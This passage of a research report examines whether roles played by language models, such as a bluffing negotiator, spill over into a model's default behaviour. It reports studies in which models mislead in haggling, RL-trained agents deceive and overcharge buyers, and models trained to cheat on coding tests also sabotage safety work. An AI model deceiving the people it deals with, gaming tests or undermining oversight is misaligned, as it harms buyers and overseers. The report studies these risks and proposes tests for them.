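where a is the level at which it settles. Among the 39 people whose ratings fitted the curve well, the median time to reach 95% of that level was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254. The longest times are extrapolations, since the study lasted only 84 days. If automaticity starts at zero, a person who needs 66 days to reach 95% gets halfway in about 15.

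The toy model of the bluffing negotiator slows down in a similar way. Its first training step adds 0.49 to each number, but a step adds less than 0.01 when the model already bluffs 98.2% of the time. Many kinds of learning level off like this, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism.

### What people take away from a situation

The mapping is weak where it assumes that a situation affects people only while it lasts. When Milgram later surveyed his volunteers, 74% said they had learned something of personal importance. Unlike a person, a model with fixed weights could go through Milgram's experiment a thousand times and be as naive in the last run as in the first, if researchers deleted the text after each run.

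Even a brief situation can change what people want. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, describes experiments in which an adult forbade a child to play with an attractive toy. Children who obeyed after only a mild threat came to like the toy less, and the change could last for weeks. Children who were threatened severely didn't come to like it less, perhaps because the threat was enough to explain their obedience.

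Describing people in a certain way can also have a lasting effect on them. The philosopher Alfano argues that calling someone virtuous can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because children who are told that they are hard-working become more studious. A system prompt that describes a model as generous may also make it act generously, but only while the description is in the context. The closest equivalent to the lasting effect in people is training a model on descriptions, as with the model that answered in German as Pangolin after it was trained on statements that Pangolin answers in German.

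When a salesman bluffs, he responds to the current buyer and also gets a little practice for the next one. In a language model, these two effects are separate, because a conversation works as practice only if someone later trains the model on the transcript. Saved notes don't change this, since the model reads them as text in a later conversation without having been trained by the earlier one.

### Pressure on the speaker, or a different speaker

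Many of Milgram's obedient volunteers sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter while they pressed the switches, and 14 of the study's 40 volunteers had fits of nervous laughter. Their distress suggests that the situation was pressuring them to act against values they still held.

An instruction to bluff can work like this if the model keeps speaking as the assistant. It resembles an order from an employer, and the assistant may refuse, hedge or comply badly. But a prompt can also change who is speaking, which the experimenters at Yale could not do to a volunteer by describing someone else. If the prompt says the speaker is a ruthless dealer who has cheated buyers for thirty years, the model may continue as that dealer, and the text may no longer contain an honest assistant who could object.

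It is uncertain how completely the speaker changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared what models say in a role with how they internally represent truth, and found that the two can differ. The paper tentatively suggests that a model playing Charles Darwin or Marie Curie adopts a character it already contains and leaves its modern factual knowledge largely intact. Such a model is like an actor speaking lines he doesn't believe. That still differs from Milgram's volunteers, who weren't acting, but the role may change the model less than its answers suggest.

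The same study also found evidence that fits less well with comparing fine-tuning to habituation. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to compare models fine-tuned on a character with emergently misaligned ones. Both groups had the same base model, training recipe and amount of data. Emergent misalignment changed the probe results more, and the misaligned models defended their claims more often. The study proposes that character training mostly selects a character the model already has, while emergent misalignment partly changes how the model represents the world.

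If that is right, a role can be in the weights and still be shallow. A model trained to play Darwin keeps the role without a prompt, much as a person keeps a habit, but it may be no more convinced of Victorian biology than a model prompted to play him. The analogy with people assumes that training has a deep influence and prompting a shallow one, so it conflates how long a role lasts with how much of the model it changes.

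### Copying answers and being rewarded for one's own

Supervised fine-tuning resembles only part of Aristotle's account. The loss rewards the model for producing the right words, much as a pupil can get full marks for dictation without understanding the grammar. Copying can still have broad effects, as the insecure-code experiments showed, but the training doesn't require anything like the choice that Aristotle thought essential.

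Reinforcement learning is closer to habituation than training on transcripts is, because the model learns from its own acts, much as people become builders by building. A negotiator trained this way may discover bluffing by trying it, which makes the bluff more its own than one copied from a transcript. But it doesn't follow that the model chose bluffing for its own sake, or for any reason at all.

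In Aristotle's account, the learner comes to enjoy the good act itself. A child who shares only while his parents hand out sweets has not yet learned to enjoy sharing. An RL reward differs from this kind of pleasure because it is a score that only guides training, and the deployed model no longer receives it. Whether a trained model has anything like enjoyment is a separate question, which we can't answer from its scores.

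Understanding is easier to investigate, because different reasons for the same answer can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that must keep its system prompt confidential. Developers could train the model to deny knowing what the prompt contains or to say that it can't disclose the contents. Both answers protect the prompt, but the first is a lie, so the persona selection model predicts that training on it will make the assistant more willing to lie in general. Aristotle might have expected a person who told that lie every day to become more willing to lie too.

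Anthropic's document is meant to foster this kind of understanding. According to a Lawfare article, Anthropic hopes Claude will grasp the relevant considerations well enough to construct any rules Anthropic might write. The article compares this with Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. But describing good judgement in a document doesn't show that training has produced it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that most writing on virtue ethics and AI hasn't explained what a disposition would be inside the machine or how to probe for one.

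Firmness is the simplest of Aristotle's conditions to test, and the results are mixed. Characters that Maiya and colleagues trained into small models often persisted after an instruction to stop role-playing, while prompted characters usually did not. But a small amount of training on unrelated harmless data could remove emergent misalignment. Few people lose a vice that quickly, and Aristotle thought some people never could.

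### Habits with cues and traits in bundles

Habit research fits fine-tuned roles better than Aristotle's account of habituation does, at least when those roles stay narrow. In a 2011 experiment, Neal, Wood and colleagues gave people fresh or week-old popcorn at a cinema. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. When people with the same habit watched music videos in a meeting room, they ate much less of the stale popcorn. A researcher studying them only in the meeting room would have missed the habit.

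Conditional misalignment causes the same problem for testers. The model that had learned poisonous fish recipes behaved well until somebody mentioned fishing. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some behaviours also appeared mostly under the prompt used in training. For testing, the comparison with people holds well, since both need to be tested in the situations where the behaviour was practised.

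The cues may differ between people and models, however. Cinema seats and the smell of popcorn are present when the habit forms, and a person can usually recognise them as cues afterwards. In a model, a cue can be text that shares a few words with the training text but means the opposite, as when an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought back the Hitler role. Habit research offers little help in predicting such cues.

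Emergent misalignment seems less like a habit than like the global, bundled kind of trait that Doris thought most people lack. Some models that learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, but we wouldn't expect writing bad code to make a programmer do the same. A person who cuts corners at work may still be a loyal friend and a careful driver. In this respect, situationism may describe people better than it describes fine-tuned models.

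One possible reason is that models learn about character from text. If Harman was right, people exaggerate how consistent others are, and novels, gossip and news reports will contain the same exaggeration. A model trained on that writing would learn that villains behave badly in every situation. This is speculative, but one could test it by training models on texts that differ in how consistently their characters behave. If it is true, common beliefs about character predict a model's conduct better than facts about human conduct do.

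### Lying for $1 and lying for $20

Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying teaches the child to bully. The child may say the same cruel words in both cases, but in the play they are part of a role. In their account, writing insecure code likewise becomes ordinary obedience, rather than a sign of malice, when the prompt requests it.

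This report makes a second comparison, not taken from either literature, with a classic experiment on attitude change. In *Cognitive consequences of forced compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Other students did the tasks but told no lie.

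Later, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. According to the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, those who had told no lie averaged −0.45, and those paid $20 gave a similar rating. Those paid $1 averaged +1.35, so the students with the better excuse for lying had changed their minds less.

Festinger explained the result with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A student who had lied for $1 had little excuse, and could feel better by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting. Daryl Bem later proposed self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their behavior much as an observer would. A student paid $20 would see that he had spoken for the money, while one paid $1 might conclude that he had meant what he said.

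Bem's theory more closely matches the persona selection model, which concerns what sort of character would give a particular answer. Bayes' rule can show the parallel. The numbers here are invented, except for the earlier assumption that a habitual liar bluffs in 50% of replies and an honest assistant in 1%.

| What happened | Possible explanation | Chance of the act if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief before | Belief after |
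|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student praises the tasks for $1 | He enjoyed them | 95% | 30% | 50% | 76% |
| Student praises the tasks for $20 | He enjoyed them | 95% | 90% | 50% | 51% |
| Model bluffs under an ordinary prompt | It is a habitual liar | 50% | 1% | 1% | 34% |
| Model bluffs under a prompt asking for bluffs | It is a habitual liar | 95% | 90% | 1% | 1.1% |

In the second and fourth rows, almost anyone would have done the same thing, so the act is poor evidence of the person's attitude or character.

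The comparison has several weak points, beginning with the human evidence. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis et al. (2024) tested a later version of the experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. They had people write an essay against their own opinion and varied how free they were to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change among people who feel they had a choice, because people who feel they had no choice have an excuse for what they wrote. The replication found no significant difference.

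But writing the essay did seem to matter. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), people who argued against their own view ended up less opposed to the position they argued for than people who wrote a neutral essay, whether or not they had much choice. This is more like ordinary fine-tuning than inoculation, because writing the essay moved people towards its position even when having little choice gave them an excuse. The replication doesn't directly test whether a large payment protects people from this change, so the 1959 result could still be right. Even so, the evidence that an excuse limits change is now probably better for language models than for people.

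The mechanisms may also differ. Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt works by making the unwanted answer likely in advance. Twenty dollars also makes a lie more likely, but according to both psychological theories, the outcome depends on how the student explains the lie afterwards. A model can learn from a training example without producing any explanation of it.

People and models also differ in what happens when the excuse returns. If inoculation ties the unwanted trait to the training prompt, as Riché and Warncke think it probably does, the trait can come back with that prompt. Nothing in the 1959 experiment suggests that its students would praise dull tasks whenever they saw a $20 note. The school play analogy has the same weakness, since we don't expect a child who played a bully to start bullying again near a stage.

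The amount of practice also differs greatly. Festinger and Carlsmith's students told one lie, while a model may train on thousands of bluffs, each under the same prompt. A fairer comparison would be a salesman whose employer has ordered him to bluff every day for ten years. The order gives him a strong excuse, but it probably would not keep the bluffing from changing him.

### Memory and reflection

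Someone who accepts these partial matches could still object that the mapping misunderstands what a person is. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that being the same person over time depends on consciousness of one's past actions. People remember much of what they have done, have some idea of who they are, and can question both. A salesman can look back on a week of bluffing, feel ashamed, and decide to behave differently. Forming a character this way differs from selecting one from a stock of characters, even if both involve drawing conclusions from past conduct.

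A defender of the mapping can reply that it depends only on the narrower claim that practice has effects outside practice. People don't always need to remember the practice to show these effects. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days even though he didn't remember having done it before.

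That reply works for skills, and perhaps for simple habits. It is less convincing for character, because tracing a star, which H.M. learned to do, is a skill rather than a character trait like honesty. Anyone who relies on the reply is comparing training to learning a skill, which leaves out most of what Aristotle and Burnyeat meant by habituation.

The defender can also question whether models lack self-knowledge. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) cites growing evidence that models can sometimes recognise and describe their own behaviour. As its title indicates, misaligned models described themselves differently after further training realigned them. These models have some information about their dispositions, even though they don't remember the training that produced them.

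Describing a disposition is only part of reflection. The salesman can notice that he has started bluffing at home and work on stopping, and his efforts are themselves practice at being honest. A model may also notice that it has been bluffing and be honest for the rest of the conversation. But unless someone retrains it or includes the resolution in the next conversation's context, it will be just as likely to bluff there.

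## Which uses of roles in AI carry a risk of spillover?

A model can carry bluffing from one conversation into another only through text or training, so the risk of spillover depends mainly on whether anyone stores the role's text or trains on its behaviour. The table ranks six uses by how directly they can change the default persona. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the last three uses could reasonably change places.

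| Use | Route to the default | What could spill, and where to | Evidence of spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation with a role prompt | None | Nothing, once the text is gone | None expected, because the weights stay fixed |
| An agent that rereads its own history | Stored text, with no change to the weights | Habits and false facts, into the agent's later tasks | A few experiments, mostly indirect |
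| Reusing a role's outputs as training data | SFT, often without the role prompt | Habits, into any model that learns from the outputs | One well-documented commercial case with mixed causes |
| A customer's fine-tuned specialist | SFT on the role | The role's conduct and weaker refusals, into the customer's other uses of the model | Many controlled experiments, often on small models |
| A personality trained into a general model | RL or SFT on a model that many people share | Side effects of the personality, into everyone's conversations | One commercial case and several experiments |
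| RL in a competitive role | A reward for winning | Deception, into other jobs | Good evidence of harm inside the role, little about bargaining or sales outside it |

A role can do harm without spillover. If a negotiating agent invents a rival bidder and the buyer overpays as a result, the buyer has lost money even if the agent never bluffs anywhere else.

### Harm without spillover

A prompt alone can cause a lot of harmful behavior within a role. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a malicious system prompt, it accepted 76.1% of harmful requests, up from none without the prompt.

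Language models can mislead each other in negotiations without a malicious prompt. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models haggle over groceries such as rice and tuna. Each seller had a lowest acceptable price and each buyer a highest one, and in some games one side knew both limits. A judge model scored how truthfully that side described its own limit, from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for full openness. A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant keeping quiet without lying.

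All five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 in these games, with no extra training. The misleading claims didn't help, since the better-informed side got the smaller share of the gains in every model. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that bidding agents also deceived in most cases, even when the prompt didn't mention deception. Giving GPT-5 permission to deceive increased the density of deception in its messages but didn't win it more bids. The firm with the bluffing negotiator may therefore gain little by asking for bluffs, but omitting the request won't make the agent honest.

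Developers' stated rules don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists honesty under ethics, which generally takes priority over being helpful to the businesses that deploy the model. Yet the two Claude models had the lowest honesty scores of the five when only one side knew both limits. The differences were small, and everyone arguably expects some bluffing in a haggle, but a buyer may pay more because of it.

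The firm can still use the same model for safety notices in a fresh conversation. It should worry about its buyers instead.

### Agents that keep their history

A long-running agent can carry the role into other work through old messages, notes and summaries. The invented £40,000 offer could end up in a sales report this way.

A prompted role doesn't necessarily get stronger over time. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic or cold moved back towards their defaults over 100 turns, especially on high-stakes subjects. The study tested tone rather than bluffing, but it suggests that a long-running negotiator may drift out of its role before it loses the facts it invented. Keeping separate notes for sales and other work would keep those facts out of the other work without retraining.

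### If deployed models kept learning

These two uses are comparatively safe because ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing as people used the model. According to the Initiative, continual learning was not yet in use at scale for frontier models in January 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that weights stay frozen in most deployments, although researchers were testing methods that update them during use.

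Some companies want to change this. Writer, a startup that sells AI tools to businesses, claims to have built "self-evolving" models that update their weights after deployment, according to The Information. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. The claim and the prediction are weak evidence that such models are widely used, and neither shows that major assistants keep separate weights for each user.

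The toy model gives an idea of what the firm would lose. Suppose its prompted agent starts with b = −4 and c = 8, so that it bluffs in 98.2% of answers with the prompt and 1.8% without it. The vendor then switches on learning, which reinforces every bluff that closes a sale and so fine-tunes the agent, although nobody decided to fine-tune it. Because the prompt already makes bluffs likely, the first reinforced bluff adds only 0.009 to b. But after 1,000 of them, b is about −2.5 and the agent bluffs in about 7% of answers without the prompt.

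The Initiative describes a similar process for refusals. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually stop refusing, even if no one attacks it. Safety tests run before deployment would then no longer describe the model in use. The Initiative suggests logging what a model learns in use and repeating the evaluation whenever the model has drifted too far from the tested version.

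### Outputs that become training data

Training on the agent's saved emails can have the same effect, and the effect is stronger if the firm leaves out the negotiator prompt.

In the toy model, removing the prompt removes c, so b alone accounts for each bluff. The first bluff adds 0.49 to b, over fifty times as much as the same bluff with the prompt. After ten bluffs, the model bluffs in about half of its answers by default. These numbers depend on an invented step size, but the larger increase without the prompt follows from the same reasoning as inoculation.

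OpenAI suspects that reuse helped its goblins spread, and mentions preference data as well as SFT examples. Preference data record which of two answers someone preferred, so they could teach a model to bluff even if nobody copied a bluff into the SFT examples. The firm would have a harder search than OpenAI did, because "another buyer has offered more" is sometimes true. To find the false cases, it would have to check the emails against buyers' actual offers.

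If the firm sold its emails to a company that trains writing assistants, the bluffing could also spread to people outside the machinery trade. There is good evidence that a verbal tic can spread this way, but the evidence for deception is indirect.

### A customer's fine-tuned specialist

When a customer fine-tunes a model for one job, the default persona changes only in the customer's copy, so any damage is limited to the customer's other uses of that copy. A firm that uses its fine-tuned negotiator only to negotiate avoids most of the possible spillover. If it also uses that copy for safety notices to save money, the experiments on emergent misalignment and role training are good reason to worry about spillover into the notices.

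The mixture of roles in the training data also matters. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on role-play data in which between 0% and 50% of the dialogues came from villains. As the share of villains rose, safety scores fell steadily and role-play improved. Like the study of 95 characters by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, this is only weak evidence about behaviour outside the role.

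OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, which it launched in August 2023. It later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access on 7 May 2026, and customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so a model fine-tuned to bluff could still be in use after the fine-tuning service ends.

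OpenAI doesn't present the closure as a safety measure. It had already blocked some training by subject. Its system rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election messages but accepted their sales and social media data (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025). A subject filter wouldn't stop the negotiator, because its transcripts look like ordinary commerce.

The firm could also train an open model itself. Each of El and Zou's training runs on 8-billion-parameter models took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. If firms fine-tune fewer models through OpenAI, they may therefore fine-tune more elsewhere, where no vendor checks the data.

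### A personality in a general model

A personality trained into a general model can affect far more people than a specialist model trained for one customer. ChatGPT users who had never selected the Nerdy personality still saw the goblins. If a vendor trained a "dealmaker" personality into its general model with a reward that happened to favour bluffs, somebody at an unrelated company could receive a misleading safety notice.

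Earlier training makes spillover harder to contain, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues found with goblins. For cheating on coding tests, prior training without a system prompt cut average narrowness from 51.0 points to 5.8. If a vendor trains a bluffing personality into a model that already has some tendency to bluff, the personality's prompt may therefore hardly confine the bluffing.

Developers also change the default persona deliberately. Anthropic's summary of the *Persona selection model* says the company trains Claude to respond warmly and to have good character generally. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the aim of such work as a stable base persona beneath every conversation, and calls the subject largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. Developers want this training to spread across contexts, so spillover here refers to its side effects.

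OpenAI's response to its models' overuse of the word "goblin" is the most detailed publicly documented repair of a selectable personality. The company found the cause only after users complained and employees noticed the word, and a subtler trait, such as a tendency to mislead slightly, would be harder to notice. The company also built new tools for auditing model behaviour.

### Roles trained to win

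The firm's last option, which researchers are already actively studying, is to reward the agent for good deals. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model learned to persuade during reinforcement learning and earned more than twice what much larger models did, including GPT-5.4. Gains like that give firms a clear reason to try it.

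Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured how such training affects honesty by training Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to its share of the gains from a deal. Honesty fell by 0.35 points on the four-point scale when they trained the buyer, and by up to 0.72 when they trained the seller. In one version, the seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers were losing money. The trained agents often made bland small talk while their offers became more extreme, so a check on their wording alone could miss the problem.

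Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single copy of the model to play both sides. It pushed prices down as a buyer and up as a seller, so at least some of what it had learned depended on the role in its prompt. But they tested only haggling, not writing a safety notice or any other task where deception would be spillover.

*Moloch's Bargain* covers three other competitive jobs. El and Zou had small Qwen and Llama models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. The prompts included instructions to stay faithful to the facts provided. A panel of 20 simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different persona, compared two versions and chose one.

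El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The first used only the winning versions and the reasoning that led to them. The second also trained the model to predict the panel's comments. Both methods are supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, but the panel's choices act much like a reward. To measure harm, El and Zou used a judge model to check new messages about 1,024 products, candidates or articles that had not appeared in training.

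| Problem in the messages | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misleading sales claims | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaign language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populist campaign language | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
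| Disinformation in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The values in nine of the ten rows rise under both methods. Real people also preferred a trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training made the pitches more appealing to people as well as to simulated shoppers.

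The paper's best-known figures make the link between gains and harms look simpler than it was. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points made 5.7% more misleading claims, while the model with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. The election figures also combine results from different models, with the vote gain coming from Llama and the harms from Qwen.

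Several of the harms are also rare or loosely defined. Qwen's 57% rise in misleading sales claims is a change from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The judge counted any number missing from the source as disinformation, even if it was true. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of biography, misleading sales claims and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

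El and Zou call the result emergent misalignment, but they tested the models only on new examples of the jobs used in training. They didn't measure whether the sales model became less honest as a general assistant. The study is moderately good evidence that training a model to win in a role makes it behave worse in that role, but it provides no direct evidence of spillover.

We have to rely on research on coding for evidence of spillover from competitive RL. Models that learned to cheat in RL have cheated under prompts that forbade it, and some have also sabotaged safety work. Something similar could probably happen to a negotiator rewarded for successful deception, but we don't know how often it happens. Competitive RL comes last in the table because the reward can teach behavior that nobody wrote down or asked for, so reviewers have no bad transcript to catch before training.

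### Testing a role before and after training

If the firm trains its negotiator, it should ask the trained and original models the same questions under several kinds of prompt. Misalignment can be conditional on the prompt, so finding none under one kind is weak evidence that there is none under the others.

| Prompt during the test | Example | What more bluffing than in the original model would suggest |
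|---|---|---|
| None | "Write a safety notice for this machine" | The default persona has changed |
| The role prompt | The firm's exact negotiator instructions | The role has been learned, perhaps beyond what the firm wanted |
| Similar roles | An estate agent or a purchasing manager | The role has spread to related jobs |
| Similar wording or subjects | An office assistant answering a question about tractors | Some feature of the training data has become a cue |
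| Opposite instructions | "Never invent a competing offer" | The habit can override an instruction, or the instruction itself acts as a cue |

Some of the questions should be unrelated to selling, or the test will miss spillover into other topics. The firm should also test the model under the role prompt on tasks where bluffing is plainly wrong, such as stating whether a machine has passed an inspection. The firm should check the model's offers and actions as well as what it says.

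Small tests can rule out only large problems. If the agent never bluffs in 300 independent answers, its true rate could still be about 1%, which a firm that sends thousands of messages a week would notice. Reliably distinguishing rates like Qwen's 0.91% and 1.43% would take even more data, roughly 6,700 independent pitches from each model. Firms that run such tests on OpenAI's Evals platform will need to move them, because OpenAI plans to close the platform on 30 November 2026.

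The firm should store the prompt and any reward with every output it keeps. Without that record, whoever assembles the next training set can't tell a bluff written under instructions from ordinary business writing. The firm should also repeat the same tests for each later round of training, including rounds that have nothing to do with negotiation.
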